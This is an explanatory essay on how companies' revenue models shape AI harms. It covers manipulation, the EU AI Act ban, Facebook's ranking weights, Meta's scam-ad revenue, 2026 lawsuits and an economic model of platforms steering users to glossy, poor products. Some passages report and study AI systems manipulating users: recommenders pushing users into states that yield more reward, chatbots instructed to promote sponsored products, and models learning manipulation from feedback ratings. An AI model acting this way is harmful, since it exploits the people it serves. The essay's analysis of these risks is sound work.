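# Corporate AI, consumer manipulation and social institutions: how commercial incentives shape AI harms

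## The claim that profit shapes AI harms, and how to test it

Companies build most of the artificial intelligence (AI) that people encounter in daily life, and they do so to earn money. Their systems order social media feeds, recommend products, set prices, answer questions and assign work. Critics argue that this commercial purpose explains much of the harm the systems do. On their view, the way companies earn money leads both to feeds that keep teenagers awake and to chatbots that flatter their users, and studying the software alone would not reveal this shared cause.

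*To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* (The Conversation, 2024) argues that the big platforms' feeds, search results and product suggestions went wrong because the companies wanted their profits to keep growing, not because of engineering. Its main example is original research on Amazon's product search. The most-clicked sponsored products, which sellers pay to have promoted, were on average 17% more expensive and stood 33% lower in Amazon's own ranking of quality, price and popularity. Amazon replied that the research overstated limited data, that it clearly marks advertisements as sponsored, and that advertising has been part of retail for decades. The figures link paid placement on one site to more expensive and lower-ranked products, but they do not show what shoppers would have bought without it.

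The broad claim that profit shapes AI harms is hard to test. Companies own nearly every widely used AI system, so a critic can blame profit for nearly any harm, and an admirer can credit it with nearly any benefit. A testable version is that, given the same technology, the way a company earns money from it changes which harms occur, how large they grow and how soon the company repairs them. This version would be wrong if chatbots funded by subscriptions and by advertising ran on the same model and misled users equally often, and if companies repaired harms to other people as quickly as harms to their own income.

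Four positions recur in the debate. Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist, describes "surveillance capitalism", in which companies collect data on people's behaviour and sell predictions of what they will do next, which gives the companies a reason to steer them. The economist Daron Acemoglu holds that companies have directed AI towards replacing and monitoring workers when they could have directed it towards making workers more productive. The monopoly diagnosis, which many readers know through the writer Cory Doctorow's word "enshittification", is that the harms come from market power, a company's ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing most of its customers. Defenders of the industry answer that markets punish abuse, because a company that mistreats people loses customers, reputation and staff.

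### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone chooses by giving them reasons or information they can see and weigh. A shop assistant persuades a customer if he points out that the more expensive of two washing machines uses half the electricity and shows him the energy label. Manipulation means changing what someone chooses, against their own interest, through hidden influence or by exploiting a weakness. The assistant manipulates the customer if he says that another buyer is coming back for the last machine at five o'clock, when there are ten more in the storeroom, and the customer rushes into buying one he cannot afford.

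Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which the target is unaware of and could not easily become aware of. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that people notice guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure and still call them manipulative. That is why the definition above also mentions exploiting a weakness. Another solution is to require only that the influencer's aim be hidden, so the target may know that somebody is trying to influence him but not to what end. This fits chatbots fairly well. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of how conversations with language models change people's beliefs, contrasts a stated intent to help or inform with a hidden intent to sell more or to keep the user from leaving.

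It is also debatable whether manipulation must leave its target worse off. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates harm in the process from harm in the outcome. On this account, manipulation always does harm in the process because it undermines a person's capacity to reason. It does harm in the outcome only if it works and the new belief or choice is bad for the person. For example, an app that used invented statistics to frighten smokers into quitting would harm them in the process but might lengthen their lives. The narrower definition, which requires a loss to the target, suits an inquiry into commercial harm, but applying it means judging what is in a customer's interest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the whole distinction as contentious in practice.

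Advertising is the old test case. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called it "the manipulation of consumer desire" in 1958. The philosopher Robert Arrington answered in 1982 that it very seldom manipulates anyone, and in 1997 Michael Phillips assembled evidence that its critics vastly overestimate its power. Showing that a product manipulates people therefore requires evidence about a particular technique and its effect on their choices, not just evidence that the product carries advertisements.

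### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, gives manipulation a legal definition. Article 5(1)(a) imposes a ban when four conditions hold together:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system employs subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The aim or the effect is a material distortion of behaviour. The technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and they decide as they otherwise would not have done.
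4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) adds a parallel ban on systems that exploit a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation.

The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) sets out how the Commission interprets these conditions. A system can fall under the ban even if nobody intended the manipulation. It may have learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earned it better ratings from the people whose feedback trained it. A chatbot that merely invents facts ("hallucinates") will usually fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards. The Commission does not regard advertising as manipulative in itself, but it does object to a hidden system that reads shoppers' emotions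 to offer them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy, which it considers manipulative. Loneliness does not count as a "specific social or economic situation", since anyone may suffer it, but a system that exploits lonely people may still fall under point (a).

The fourth condition limits the ban most. The Commission takes the number of victims into account, but it also requires that the effect on each individual be material and significant. A sales chatbot that cost each of ten million shoppers two euros would cause twenty million euros of damage but would probably fall outside Article 5. EU consumer law has no such threshold and might still cover it. Akbulut and colleagues used a lower threshold in their research, partly because experimenters may not ethically inflict serious harm on participants, and partly because small harms to individuals may add up to a large one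 for society.

A breach of the bans can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities gained the power to enforce the bans on 2 August 2025. About a year after the bans began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reviewed them in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* and found that no authority had announced any action under them. The first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules, in October 2026, concerned incidents at AI laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, extended Article 5 to systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Those additions took effect on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).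 The amendments did not change the wording on manipulation.

### How a product earns money, and who bears the cost

A revenue model is the way a product earns money, such as advertising, subscription, commission, or sales to businesses. Each model rewards the company for something different. Advertisers pay for attention or clicks, subscribers keep paying until they cancel, and a marketplace earns its commission when a sale goes through. A business that buys software for its staff pays for what managers value, which may differ from what the staff would choose. Many products combine several of these models.

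Engagement is measured use of a product, such as time spent, messages sent or return visits. Companies track it because they can count it within hours, while a customer's long-term satisfaction takes months to show and is hard to measure even then. But an hour somebody enjoyed and an hour somebody regrets look the same in the data.

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than the company whose action causes it. A textbook example is factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing. Economists often use the word only for costs to people outside the transaction. In a wider sense, it also covers costs to a product's own users, as long as the company doesn't end up bearing them. The company does bear some of them if users cancel, sue or complain to a newspaper.

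Market structure means how many companies compete, how easily customers can leave, and who the paying customer is. People who use a free service are not its paying customers, so their annoyance costs the company money only when they use the service less. The Conversation's article also includes costs, regulation and available finance, since these affect what a company gains by treating people well or badly.

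### Three predictions

If the claim is right, three things should follow:

1. The same technology behaves differently under different revenue models.
2. A harm grows as a company tunes a system harder for a measure tied to revenue.
3. Companies repair harms that cost them money sooner than harms that fall on others.

The ideal test of whether the revenue model matters would keep the AI model fixed and change only the commercial goal. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) comes close. In two randomised studies with 2,012 participants, it compared ordinary search results containing sponsored products, a chatbot that merely displayed such products, and a chatbot told to promote them. Adding the instruction to persuade had an effect roughly ten times as large as moving from search to chat. But the researchers wrote that instruction themselves, so the result shows what a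 commercial goal can do to a chatbot's behaviour, not how often companies set one. Comparisons between real products are harder to interpret because subscription and free services attract different people. Subscriptions can also encourage harm, since they reward companies for making cancellation difficult. The claim that the revenue model matters fails if products built on the same AI model treat their users alike however they make money.

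The prediction about tuning is based on how such systems learn. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say that a system has an incentive for some behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. They illustrate this with a system that recommends posts. At each step, the user is in some state, which covers mood, habits and tastes. The system selects posts and receives a reward, such as minutes of viewing. If training maximises the total reward over many steps, the system gains by choosing posts that shift the user into states from which later reward is easier to obtain. It might steer people into a long video series that they finish only because they have already sunk hours into it, even if no designer planned this.

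Carroll and colleagues note that a system may fail to act on an incentive because it has too little data, training or capacity. If profit shapes AI harms, harm should increase as a system is tuned more heavily to a measure linked to revenue. Finding no increase would count against the claim. So would finding an equally steep increase in a system tuned to a measure with no link to revenue, since the fault would then lie with hard optimisation in general. Researchers also need to measure the harm directly. Across nine experiments with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of a model's manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Counting manipulative sentences in transcripts is therefore a poor way to measure their effect on readers.

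The claim predicts that companies will repair problems sooner when those problems hurt their own business. To test this, one can try to establish when the company learned of each harm, who was bearing the cost at that point, and when the company repaired it. A company that promptly fixed a problem that was expensive for outsiders, with no lawsuit, fine or scandal in view, would be evidence against the claim. So would a company that left a problem alone while it was losing revenue because of it. The comparison can mislead because some faults are easier to fix than others. Almost any repair can also look self-interested afterwards, because someone can always say that the company feared for its reputation. An observer therefore has to identify the cost to the company before the repair, rather than infer it from the repair.

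### Rival explanations

Profit has competitors as an explanation, and more than one cause may be at work in the same case.

The technology itself may be at fault. Language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of flattery, pressure and deceit, and Carroll and colleagues identify imitation of it as one way a model can come to manipulate people without anyone intending it. If imitation were the only cause, a model that a university gave away free would manipulate people as much as a commercial one. Models may also learn the behaviour from their training text and then do it more often because of commercial tuning.

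Companies tend to favour the explanation that their products give users what they want. People may like long feeds and agreeable chatbots, and companies may simply be meeting that demand. If people stay with a product when they understand the alternative and can switch without expense or inconvenience, that supports the explanation. Evidence against it includes people saying they wish the product did not exist, or paying for tools to limit their own use of it.

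Honest mistakes are common in AI systems, which even their makers understand poorly. Such mistakes should cost the company money about as often as they earn it money, and the company should correct them soon after finding them. A series of mistakes that all raise revenue would be harder to explain as accidental.

Fraudsters, propagandists and other outside bad actors also use AI and the platforms that run on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats their misuse of AI to manipulate people as a separate risk. If they cause the harm, it should rise and fall with their efforts, whatever the platform's revenue model. This explanation is weaker when the platform takes a share of what they spend, because the platform then has a reason to remove them slowly.

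## Meta and YouTube: feeds ranked for engagement, and advertisements for scams

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and Google owns YouTube. Advertisers provide nearly all of Meta's revenue and pay for most of YouTube's free service, so both companies tend to earn more when people watch for longer. The long record of their feeds makes it possible to check whether harm grows as a company tunes a system for engagement.

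### How a feed ranks posts

A recommendation system is software that chooses what each user sees. When somebody opens the app, it typically works in four steps:

1. It collects posts that it could show, from friends, groups, followed accounts and strangers.
2. For each post, it estimates the probability that this user will like it, reshare it, comment on it and so on. A model trained on people's past behaviour supplies the estimates.
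3. It multiplies each probability by a weight, which the company's staff choose, and adds up the results.
4. It sorts the posts by their totals and puts the highest first.

A post's score is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃, where each p is the predicted probability of one action and each w is that action's weight. Real systems predict many more than three actions and add further rules, for example to remove banned material.

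Suppose the system has two posts to show Anna, a friend's holiday photograph and an angry complaint about parking charges. The table gives invented probabilities that she will like, reshare or comment on each post, and each post's score under two sets of weights for those actions.

| Post | Like | Reshare | Comment | Score with weights 1, 2, 2 | Score with weights 1, 5, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
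| Holiday photograph | 30% | 1% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Parking complaint | 6% | 2% | 5% | 0.20 | 1.66 |

With the second set of weights, the complaint scores 1 × 0.06 + 5 × 0.02 + 30 × 0.05 = 1.66 and overtakes the photograph, although Anna's predicted behaviour hasn't changed. Nobody wrote a rule favouring anger, but arguments attract comments, and comments now have a higher weight. Commercial goals affect the feed most directly through these weights.

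### The 2018 change to Facebook's formula

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that Facebook would favour "meaningful social interactions" among friends and family over passively watched videos. He expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal used internal documents to describe the new scoring in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021). A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned thirty. The second set of weights in the table follows these values.

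Staff were responding partly to research that linked passive scrolling to lower well-being, and partly to a fall in comments and original posts during 2017, which they worried might eventually drive people away. Data scientists at the company soon warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. European political parties told Meta that they had shifted to more negative posts because these now reached more people.

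In 2020 Meta stopped using predictions of long reshare chains to boost posts about politics and health. According to a manager's note, Zuckerberg did not want to extend this fix to other subjects if it materially reduced the interactions that the ranking formula counted. The company replied that a ranking change had not caused the world's divisions, and that partisan hostility had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

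The history of Facebook's angry-face reaction complicates the charge. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the Washington Post reported, in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021), that from 2017 Facebook counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. By 2019 its researchers had confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Meta lowered the angry face's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and they were as active as before. Since activity did not fall, lost revenue cannot explain the delay, but fear of losing revenue or ordinary slowness might.

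These documents came from Frances Haugen, a former product manager who was campaigning for regulation, so they may overrepresent the analyses that alarmed staff. But outside researchers found a similar pattern on Twitter. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one. The ranked feed contained more political tweets that expressed anger and hostility to the other side, and readers did not prefer the political tweets it selected.

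### The verdicts of March 2026

The lawsuits that reached juries in 2026 focused more on what keeps children in the app than on the order of posts. On 25 March, a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and YouTube to pay $6 million to a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified as KGM. Half was compensatory damages and half punitive, and Meta's share was 70% and YouTube's 30%. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* that the jurors decided the companies knew their platforms were dangerous to minors, or likely to be, and had failed to warn of it adequately. Ten of the twelve jurors consistently sided with KGM, and the verdict required nine.

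Her lawyers targeted the design of the apps because under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, websites are not responsible for what their users post. Jurors were told to ignore the content of the posts and videos she had seen. The lawyers pointed to endless feeds, videos that start by themselves, constant notifications and beauty filters. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) describes internal Meta documents that they also showed the jury. In one, staff wrote that to succeed with teenagers "we must bring them in as tweens". According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, even though Instagram requires users to be at least 13.

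Meta blamed KGM's troubles on a turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it resembles television more than a social network, and that KGM had averaged about a minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos. Both companies said there is no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness. Zuckerberg asked the jury why people would keep using a product if they felt they were not having a good experience.

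KGM's lawyers had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, not that the apps caused her depression and anxiety. The verdict therefore settles little about the apps' effects on teenagers in general, and it did not depend on ranking weights. The internal documents are better evidence of motive because they connect recruiting children with growth.

A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. It found that Meta had misled the public about the safety of its platforms and had failed to protect young users from child predators. The state had built its case partly on decoy accounts that investigators used to pose as children. Outside offenders commit this harm, whatever Meta's revenue model, but the jury held the company responsible for its own failures and public statements.

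The companies are contesting both verdicts. The Los Angeles judge rejected their requests for a new trial in June, and Meta filed notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube on 13 July (So, 2026, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*). About 2,000 related lawsuits were pending at the time of the verdict. Meta also said it would appeal in New Mexico (ABC News, 2026, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*). A second phase of that case, in which a judge would consider whether Meta had created a public nuisance, was due to begin in May. A much larger New Mexico order, for $25 billion in October 2026, came in a separate case about privacy on Facebook (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*).

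In August 2026 Meta ended another trial, in Oakland, by settling with nearly every state except New Mexico and Florida. It agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years, set default time limits for young users and disable features such as "like" counts (Times Republican, *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*, 2026). The default limit for users under 18 is two hours a day (ABC7 New York, *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial*, 2026). The deal required court approval.

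Even the full sum would come to $1.8 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of more than $200 billion. The time limit may matter more, because it directly restricts engagement. Meta said that the changes built on its longstanding efforts, but it agreed to them during a trial and five months after two costly verdicts. *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit* (Holt, 2026) reports that Meta also called on YouTube and TikTok to set limits for teenagers.

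### Advertisements for scams

Scam advertisements tie Meta's revenue to harm more directly than endless feeds do, because fraudsters pay Meta to show them. Personalisation can make the harm worse, since people who click on one scam advertisement are likely to see more. The main evidence comes from internal documents written between 2021 and 2025, which Jeff Horwitz described in the Reuters article *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* in November 2025.

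Late in 2024, Meta's staff projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. The figure covers illegal casinos and banned medical products as well as fraud. Staff estimated that advertisements with clear signs of fraud brought in $7 billion a year and were shown 15 billion times a day. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the 10.1% "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He said the true share was lower but declined to provide it.

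Meta bans an advertiser only if its systems estimate at least a 95% chance that the advertiser is a fraudster. If the estimates are accurate, about nine of every ten advertisers who score 90% are fraudsters, but all ten may go on advertising. A lower threshold would ban more honest businesses by mistake, and Meta would lose them as customers. But when Meta wrongly admits a fraudster, users bear most of the losses.

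Advertisers compete for space in an auction, and Meta makes suspected scammers below the threshold pay more to win. This "penalty bid" should drive some of them away, while those who still win bring Meta more money per advertisement. Stone said tests showed fewer reports of scams and a slight fall in advertising revenue. If so, the policy was not simply a way to profit from fraud.

In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take measures that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. That amount included revenue lost from blocking harmless advertisements by mistake. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, though the manager in charge had written about "specific revenue guardrails". Staff expected fines of up to $1 billion. They noted that the scam advertisements with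 the highest legal risk earned $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than any settlement with regulators would cost.

Stone denied that Meta acts only when forced. He said users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and the company had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025. Internally, Meta aimed to reduce the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and to 5.8% in 2027.

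The documents also indicate that in 2022 Meta directed staff to focus mainly on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because they risked upsetting advertisers and public figures and so threatened revenue. Safety staff estimated that by 2023 the company was ignoring or wrongly rejecting 96% of users' valid reports of scam messages. This fits the prediction that companies first repair the harms that cost them money. The evidence is unusually good because staff recorded the commercial reason at the time.

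In December 2025 Reuters published further reports on Meta's advertising from China and its dealings with regulators, which appear in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta calculated in 2024 that about 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% within half a year. Meta then asked the team to pause its work, after what a document called a strategy "pivot" and a "follow-up from Zuck", and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen back to about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

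Companies that depend on advertising can still verify who their advertisers are. Google, for example, says it has verified the identity of more than 90% of its advertisers. An internal Meta review in April 2025 concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google. Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost it about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue, and decided to do so only where the law required it.

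Taiwan required verification and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profits there, and the company complied. Taiwan's government says that advertisements for investment scams fell by 96%, although it introduced other measures as well. Meta's own tests found that verification reduced scam advertisements by as much as 29% in the places that required it. However, Meta's system then showed the blocked advertisements more often in other countries, so the revenue and part of the harm moved there.

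The US Virgin Islands sued Meta over scam advertisements in December 2025. That month, the European Commission confirmed that it had sent Meta a formal request for information. California's Santa Clara County sued in May 2026, and on 22 October Rhode Island became the first US state to sue, according to *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026). Rhode Island wants penalties, repayment to consumers and an order to address the scams. Meta calls the suit unfounded and says it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in the past year.

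Section 230 may decide some of these cases. Meta has invoked the law's protection in a dispute with the Consumer Federation of America, a consumer group, which argues that the protection does not extend that far (MediaPost, *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). Rhode Island alleges in its lawsuit that Meta did more than carry other people's advertisements and also helped to design them and to find the people most likely to respond (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*).

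### Experiments on leaving or changing the feed

Zuckerberg's question to the jury is a fair statement of the industry's defence, and economists have tested it by paying people to stop using Facebook. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues randomly selected some users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US elections. This freed about an hour a day. These users became slightly happier, by 0.09 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ), and their political views became less polarised, but they knew less about the news. After the month ended, they used Facebook less than the comparison group.

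A larger study by Allcott and others, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), found smaller gains, about 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. So people keep using products that leave them, on average, slightly less happy. These average effects on adults are much smaller than the injury KGM described, but a minority could still be seriously harmed, and the results are weak evidence about children.

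People may also stay because everyone else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked US students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks while others remained. The students wanted $59 on average, but they would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. Continued use is therefore weak evidence that people are glad the product exists.

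Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, which confirms that ranking raises engagement, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook but more content from untrustworthy sources, so Meta's ranking was also filtering out some poor material. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment, which probably made its ranked feed look better than usual.

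The best evidence that advertising does users little harm comes from Facebook, which withheld all advertisements from a small, randomly chosen group for nine years. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, offered 53,166 users, some with advertisements and some without, money to give up Facebook for a month (*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, 2024). If advertisements were a serious nuisance, the people who saw them should have accepted less, but the study found no significant difference. The typical user wanted about $32, and the study was large enough to rule out a cost from advertisements of more than about a tenth of that.

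This is strong evidence that ordinary advertisements bother the typical user very little, or that useful ones make up for the rest. It is weaker evidence about fraud, because the few people who lose their savings barely affect a median. It also does not measure the full effect of the revenue model, since both groups used Facebook, which Meta had designed to earn money from advertising.

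## An economic model of a platform that recommends attractive but poor products

Experiments on Facebook can measure how a feed or its advertisements affect people, but not when a company profits from recommending something bad for them. In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical model of this problem. They agree with Zuboff that companies use data to change people's behaviour, but argue that the change may benefit people, since a company can also steer them towards good products. Their model sets out the conditions under which a company steers people towards good products or bad ones.

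The central idea is "glossiness", meaning features that make a product seem better than it is, at least for a while. Examples are attractive packaging, exaggerated benefits and costs that appear only later. The economists mention mobile games such as Candy Crush, which attract players with sophisticated graphics and early success, then earn money from in-game purchases.

### What the user and the platform know

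A platform hosts n products and deals with one user. At each moment it offers her one product at a price p, and she buys it or declines. If she buys, the platform earns p, and she gains the product's quality minus p. The last column of the table gives values for the example that follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Quality: 1 for a good product, 0 for a poor one | Worth €10 a month, or nothing |
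| α | Glossiness: 1 while gloss hides a poor product's faults, otherwise 0 | Product A: 0; product B: 1 |
| λ | Probability that a poor product starts out glossy | 0.2 |
| μ | The user's belief: how probable she thinks it is that the product is good | Starts at 0.50 for A and 0.48 for B |
| γ | Rate at which a poor product without gloss reveals its faults | 0.69, so half are found out each month |
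| ρ | Rate at which gloss wears off | 0 at first, then very high |
| r | Rate at which both sides discount the future | 0, over five months |

In the model, good products are never glossy. The platform and the user both know this, and they know λ, γ and ρ. In the "pre-AI" setting, neither knows which products are glossy. In the "post-AI" setting, the platform has learned which products are glossy from the behaviour of similar users, so it also knows that those products are poor. The user does not realise that the platform knows this, so she learns nothing from its choice of what to offer her.

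She learns only by using a product. A poor product without gloss eventually produces "bad news", which proves that it is poor. A good product never does, and neither does a poor one while its gloss lasts. As long as she keeps buying and no bad news arrives, her belief changes according to two equations:

dμ/dt = μ(1 − μ)(1 − λₜ)γ

dλₜ/dt = λₜ((1 − λₜ)γ − ρ)

Here λₜ is the probability that the product is still glossy at time t, given that it is poor. In the first equation, each month without a visible fault raises her opinion of the product. Her opinion rises faster when faults usually show quickly (high γ) and more slowly when gloss is more likely to be hiding them (high λₜ). She allows for gloss correctly, and her only error is about what information the platform has.

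The platform charges the highest price the consumer will accept, p = μ, where μ is her belief that the product is good. In the pre-AI setting, her beliefs are right on average, so she breaks even on average. In this setting, the platform offers the product she believes in most and keeps offering it until bad news arrives, because until then her belief in it, and so the price, can only rise.

### One user and two language courses

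Suppose Maya buys language courses by the month. Unlike Course A, Course B is glossy, with easy early lessons and a cheerful progress chart. But Course B teaches her nothing.

Maya expects that, of 100 courses that look just like A to her, 50 are good, 10 are poor and glossy, and 40 are poor without gloss. After a month, faults have appeared in half of those 40. Of the 80 courses that remain, 50 are good, so her belief that any one of them is good is 62.5%, and its price rises from €5 to €6.25. The platform can rule out the 10 glossy courses from the start, so its initial belief that A is good is 50 out of 90, or 56%.

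The table shows how beliefs change if Maya uses a course from the first month, no bad news arrives and gloss does not wear off. The formulas in Acemoglu and colleagues' online appendix give the same figures.

| Month | Maya's belief in A | Platform's belief in A | Maya's belief in B | Platform's belief in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% | 48% | 0% |
| 2 | 63% | 71% | 61% | 0% |
| 3 | 71% | 83% | 70% | 0% |
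| 4 | 77% | 91% | 75% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 95% | 79% | 0% |

Before AI, the platform offers A first because Maya rates it slightly higher. After AI, it offers B because it knows that B will not disappoint her within the five months. It collects about €33.25 if it starts with B, but can expect only €32.35 if it starts with A and switches to B when bad news arrives, because A may fail and Maya would then start again on B at a price of €4.80.

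Maya loses the whole €33.25. Had she started with A, she would have lost €4.57 on average, because A has a 56% chance of being good but her fallback is worthless. Steering her to B earns the platform an extra €0.90 and increases her expected loss by €28.68. A small commercial advantage can therefore lead a platform to do much greater harm to a consumer. But the advantage depends on Maya's initial belief in B, and the platform would have offered A if that belief had been below about 45%.

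### When gloss lasts and when it fades

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for any values of r, γ and λ if gloss lasts long enough. There is always some level of ρ at or below which the platform's new knowledge raises its profit but lowers both the user's average gain and the sum of profit and gain. This happens because the highest prices come late, after many uneventful months. A product without gloss may fail before then, whereas a glossy one keeps its good reputation. The platform is therefore willing to offer a glossy product that the user rates slightly lower than another. The economists call this the "manipulation effect".

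The platform harms the user only when she rates the glossy product a close second, because it then moves that product ahead of one that might have been good. If she already rates the glossy product highest, she would have received it before AI too. If she rates it far below the others, the platform doesn't offer it first.

If gloss fades quickly, the result reverses. Suppose it vanishes almost at once, and Maya starts out 60% sure that B is good and 50% sure that A is. Before AI, the platform offers B first. After AI, it knows that B is poor and that she will probably find this out within a month or two. Over five months, it can expect €31.37 if it starts with A and €29.59 with B, so it offers A. Maya gains about €8.98 more on average than if she had started with B. This is the "helpfulness effect", and for any r, γ and λ it dominates once ρ is high enough. Profit, the user's average gain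 and the sum of the two all rise.

The user can benefit even though the platform charges the most she is willing to pay, because that price depends on how good she believes the product is. When the platform knows that a product is better than she thinks, she pays less than it is worth to her.

The platform's profit rises in both cases, since it could always ignore what it has learned. The theorems cover only gloss that lasts very long or fades very fast, and don't establish which effect is larger in between. They also qualify the claim that profit shapes AI harms. The company has the same technology and aim in both cases, but whether it helps or harms users depends on how soon they discover a bad purchase. More data should increase the harm only where users are slow to discover it.

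### Why more products can make things worse

More choice normally helps a buyer, but in this model it also gives the platform more chances to find a glossy product. With Maya's λ of 0.2 and beliefs near 50%, each product has about a 10% chance of being glossy. The chance that at least one is glossy rises from 19% with two products to 65% with ten and 88% with twenty.

The proof that an extra product harms the user assumes that gloss lasts, that the user starts with nearly the same belief (close to 50%) in every product, and that there are already enough products. When her beliefs are this similar, the platform offers a glossy product whenever it has one. The number of existing products matters because an extra product is also a fallback if the first one fails. That benefit shrinks as the catalogue grows, but the risk from gloss does not. With a λ of 0.2, three existing products are enough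 for the harm to outweigh the benefit.

The theorem does not cover shoppers with strong, well-founded opinions, who could still gain from a larger catalogue. In *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2023) considered limits on platform size but thought these might be too blunt.

### How much depends on the assumptions

According to the economists, the main results don't depend on some of the model's simplifications. They still hold if the platform sometimes misjudges which products are glossy, or if it can also estimate quality directly. They also hold if some glossy products are good, as long as poor products are more likely to be glossy.

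A more demanding assumption is that Maya learns what a course is worth to her only through bad news. This is plausible for language courses, food supplements or financial products, whose benefits are slow to appear or hard to judge. It is much less plausible for shoes, because buyers can tell on the first day if they are uncomfortable.

The price rule is also unusual, since many online shops let sellers set one price for everybody. Whether companies charge individuals according to their data is a separate question, but manipulation doesn't depend on that rule. In *Steering Fallible Consumers*, Heidhues, Köster and Kőszegi (2023) studied an intermediary that earns a fixed commission and recommends one of many products, all at fixed prices. A buyer judges each product by its true value plus a mistake. If the intermediary accurately selects products by their true value, every buyer benefits.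 If it selects them by the size of the buyer's mistake, it may recommend a credit card with complicated fees to somebody who will overlook them.

Accurate steering of this second kind harms buyers who don't suspect it, unless they were previously turning down products that would have been good for them. Life insurance may be an exception, because many working-age people buy too little of it. When the intermediary can also set the price, it charges more to exploit the mistake. This supports the conclusion that data about people's errors is more dangerous than data about their needs, although both models assume that buyers don't recognize the steering.

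### If users know they are being steered

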